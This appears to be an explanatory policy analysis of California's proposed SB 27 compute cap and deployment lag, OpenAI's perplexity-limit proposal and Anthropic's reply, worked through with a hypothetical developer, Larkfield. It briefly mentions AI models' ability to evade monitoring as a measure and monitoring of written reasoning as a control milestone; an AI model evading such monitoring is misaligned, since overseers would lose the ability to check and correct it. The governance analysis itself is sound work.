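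The main duties fall on a "very large frontier developer". This is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield would qualify because it spends $1.5 billion a year and trained Lark with 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP.

The cap limits the share of computing that such a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Legislators have left the percentage blank. Suppose they choose 50 percent, and Larkfield uses 60 percent of its computing for research and 40 percent for customers. To comply, Larkfield could move a sixth of its research computing to other work, or it could keep its research unchanged and buy a fifth more chips, all for serving customers. A cap on a share therefore restricts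 research less at a company whose sales are growing quickly.

The bill's waiting period, which the AI Futures Project calls a "deployment lag", starts at the last change to the weights of any model above 10^25 FLOP. Until it ends, the developer may only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security work. The developer can't use it to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill also leaves the length of the lag blank.

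Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing. According to Lifland and colleagues, the reports would also cover model capabilities and staff surveys on how much AI helps with the work. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum amount of computing for safety, or limit the rate of progress in other ways. Using those powers would require a lot of judgement, so the bill is only partly automatic.

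Both the cap and the lag would start on 1 April 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves three months before the start date. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. To take effect in April, the bill would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

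### A 60-day lag and a developer that updates every 30 days

If the lag is 60 days and Larkfield changes Lark's weights every 30 days, the outcome depends on whether an updated Lark counts as the same model.

| Day | New version | Usable for research if all versions share one clock | Usable for research if each version has its own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | None | None |
| 30 | B | None | None |
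| 60 | C | None | A |
| 90 | D | None | B |
| 120 | E | None | C |

If Lark has a single clock, every update resets it, so the clock never gets past 30 days and Larkfield's researchers can never use Lark. The share of time in which they can use it is 1 − L/U, where L is the lag and U is the interval between updates, or zero if L is greater than U. Updating every 90 days would let them use Lark a third of the time, and every 180 days two-thirds of the time, so Larkfield would have a strong reason to update Lark less often.

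If each version has its own waiting period, Larkfield would freeze a copy at every update while the customers' version keeps changing. From day 60, its researchers would always have a copy two updates behind the newest. Changing Lark less often would only make their copy older. The two readings therefore give the developer opposite incentives about how often to update, and a law would have to specify which one applies. Separate waiting periods seem better because they don't penalize a company for improving what its customers use.

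Either reading could delay Larkfield's safety patch. With one clock, a patch that took 10^22 FLOP would bar Lark from research for another two months, so Larkfield might put it off. With separate clocks, researchers would go on using the flawed version while the patched one waited 60 days. Legislators could exempt patches, but then someone would have to decide what counts as one. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which would let most patches through, but it also requires someone to measure the capabilities.

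### Ways round the bill

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass and think that, quite optimistically, it could provide an extra year or so. They are not neutral, since they advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, but they also list many weaknesses in it.

Their main objection is to the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP, because a new model that small can probably outperform larger models a few months older. Larkfield could use its small model (3.8 x 10^24 FLOP) for research the day it finished training, while Lark was still waiting. The group would remove or revise the exemption. The threshold also affects who is covered, since only spending on models above it seems to count towards the $1 billion. If Larkfield could assign $600 million of its budget to smaller models, its counted spending would fall to $900 million and it would escape both the cap and the lag.

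The cap also lets each company choose how to measure compute and which chips to assign to which work. Suppose Larkfield has identical chips and assigns half to research, where they average 40 percent of their rated speed, and half to serving customers, where they average 20 percent. Research then uses 50 percent of the rated capacity but 67 percent of the operations performed. Larkfield would meet a 50 percent cap on research if it measured rated capacity, but would exceed the cap by 17 percentage points if it counted operations.

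Outsourcing may be the hardest gap to close. A start-up that buys access to Lark is not a very large frontier developer, so it could use the newest version for AI research immediately, and its work would not count towards Larkfield's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the big companies. Larkfield might hire the start-up's staff, buy the company, or read its papers. A ban on buying the results would cover at most the first two.

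The bill requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit before then. One of the group's forecasters puts the median date for AI that matches the best human researchers at May 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, verification will start after the period the bill was written for.

The maximum fine for each violation on each day is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill sets no minimum. Suppose early use of a new Lark in research is worth $5 million a week to Larkfield, the value assumed earlier for its reinforcement-learning round. Skipping a 60-day lag would then gain it $43 million. A fine of $1 million a day would total $60 million, but with a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected fine is $12 million. A fine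 of that size would deter Larkfield only if the chance of discovery exceeded 71 percent. Deterrence therefore depends largely on the percentage legislators choose and how close to the maximum courts are willing to go.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of slowing down usually argue that others will not slow down too. California can bind companies that do business there, but it can't make a Chinese laboratory wait 60 days. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) relates the reply that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as chip controls. Lifland partly agrees with the opponents. He thinks making the risk very small would take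 many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it probably needs an agreement with China.

Delay also postpones benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gives faster scientific discovery, new treatments and stronger defences against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. A lag on using new models for AI research would hold back fairly few of these benefits, because a hospital could still use a new model on the first day. Patients would only wait longer for the benefits of the next models. If those models greatly sped up medicine, a two-month delay would still be a serious loss.

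Mowshowitz expects some critics to call the bill regulatory capture that favours large companies, and he rejects the charge because the restrictions fall only on the leading companies. That seems right for the cap and the lag, which leave a start-up free to do what Larkfield can't. David Sacks's complaint about small developers also has little force against a rule that starts at $1 billion of spending. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about the cap, which limits a fraction of a company's computing.

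A federal law could also preempt the scheme. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, could conflict with parts of California's proposals. Amodei would prefer a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

OpenAI has suggested limiting what a model learns instead of how a company uses it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

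The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's loss figures, measured on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be.

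OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

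Perplexity fixes one fault of compute thresholds. A better algorithm lowers a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, but need not change its FLOP total. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

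### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the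 later model was far more useful.

Developers could also easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could surely still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly wherever that letter came up.

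Kaplan's third worry is that if the limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a related point from Anthropic, that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. They might then jump well past the old limit as soon as it was raised.

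Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each measures it on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 1.00. If the other splits it into 1,400, its average is 0.71, which would put it almost inside Pachocki's window for new abilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this if both companies used the same test text. They would also have to keep that text out of training, so an embedded evaluator might be the best person to hold it.

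Pachocki had already acknowledged the problems with comparisons and with advances after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also sees these measures as complementing Amodei's waiting period, which would give them a use that doesn't depend on loss alone.

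### How these rules compare with reviews

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Delay | Likely ways round it | Staff needed | What it reveals about a model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Voluntary in the United States, for selected models | About six weeks, plus any queue | Calling a change minor, or hiding it | Eight specialists per review | A good deal, within the limits of the tests |
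| Waiting period | 14 days voluntary at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed by Amodei; length blank in SB 27 | Fixed, and only for research use | Models below 10^25 FLOP; outside companies | A few auditors per company | Nothing |
| Compute cap | Proposed in SB 27 | Slower research, with no set wait | Choice of accounting method | A few auditors per company | Nothing, though it shows a company's priorities |
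| Perplexity limit | Proposed by OpenAI | None below the limit, then open-ended | Worse scores on purpose; more reinforcement learning | A few testers | A rough idea of ability, and nothing about behaviour |

The main advantage of waiting periods over reviews is that the delay is predictable. Any number of versions can wait at once, so 400 a year would not form a queue, and a developer would know the end date on the day it finished training. An understaffed reviewer could keep the same developer waiting for 31 weeks. An auditor also doesn't need to understand the model to check that the developer waited. The hashes in Shavit's scheme would show when the weights last changed, and the company's logs should show which version its research agents were running.

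But a 60-day waiting period does not make a model any safer. Larkfield could serve a flawed Lark to the public throughout, since the lag restricts only research. After the lag, it could give its agents live internet access without starting another lag, because that changes no weights. Design-change triggers would catch this, so a waiting period can't replace them.

A waiting period is more useful if evaluators review the model during it. In 60 days, six embedded evaluators have about 51 working weeks between them, slightly more than the 48 that a full review takes. They could finish one before Larkfield was free to use the new Lark for research, so the review would add no further delay. In Anthropic's 14 days, the same team has 12 working weeks, enough for a quarter of a review. In either case the waiting period ends whatever the evaluators find, so the law would need to let someone extend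 it.
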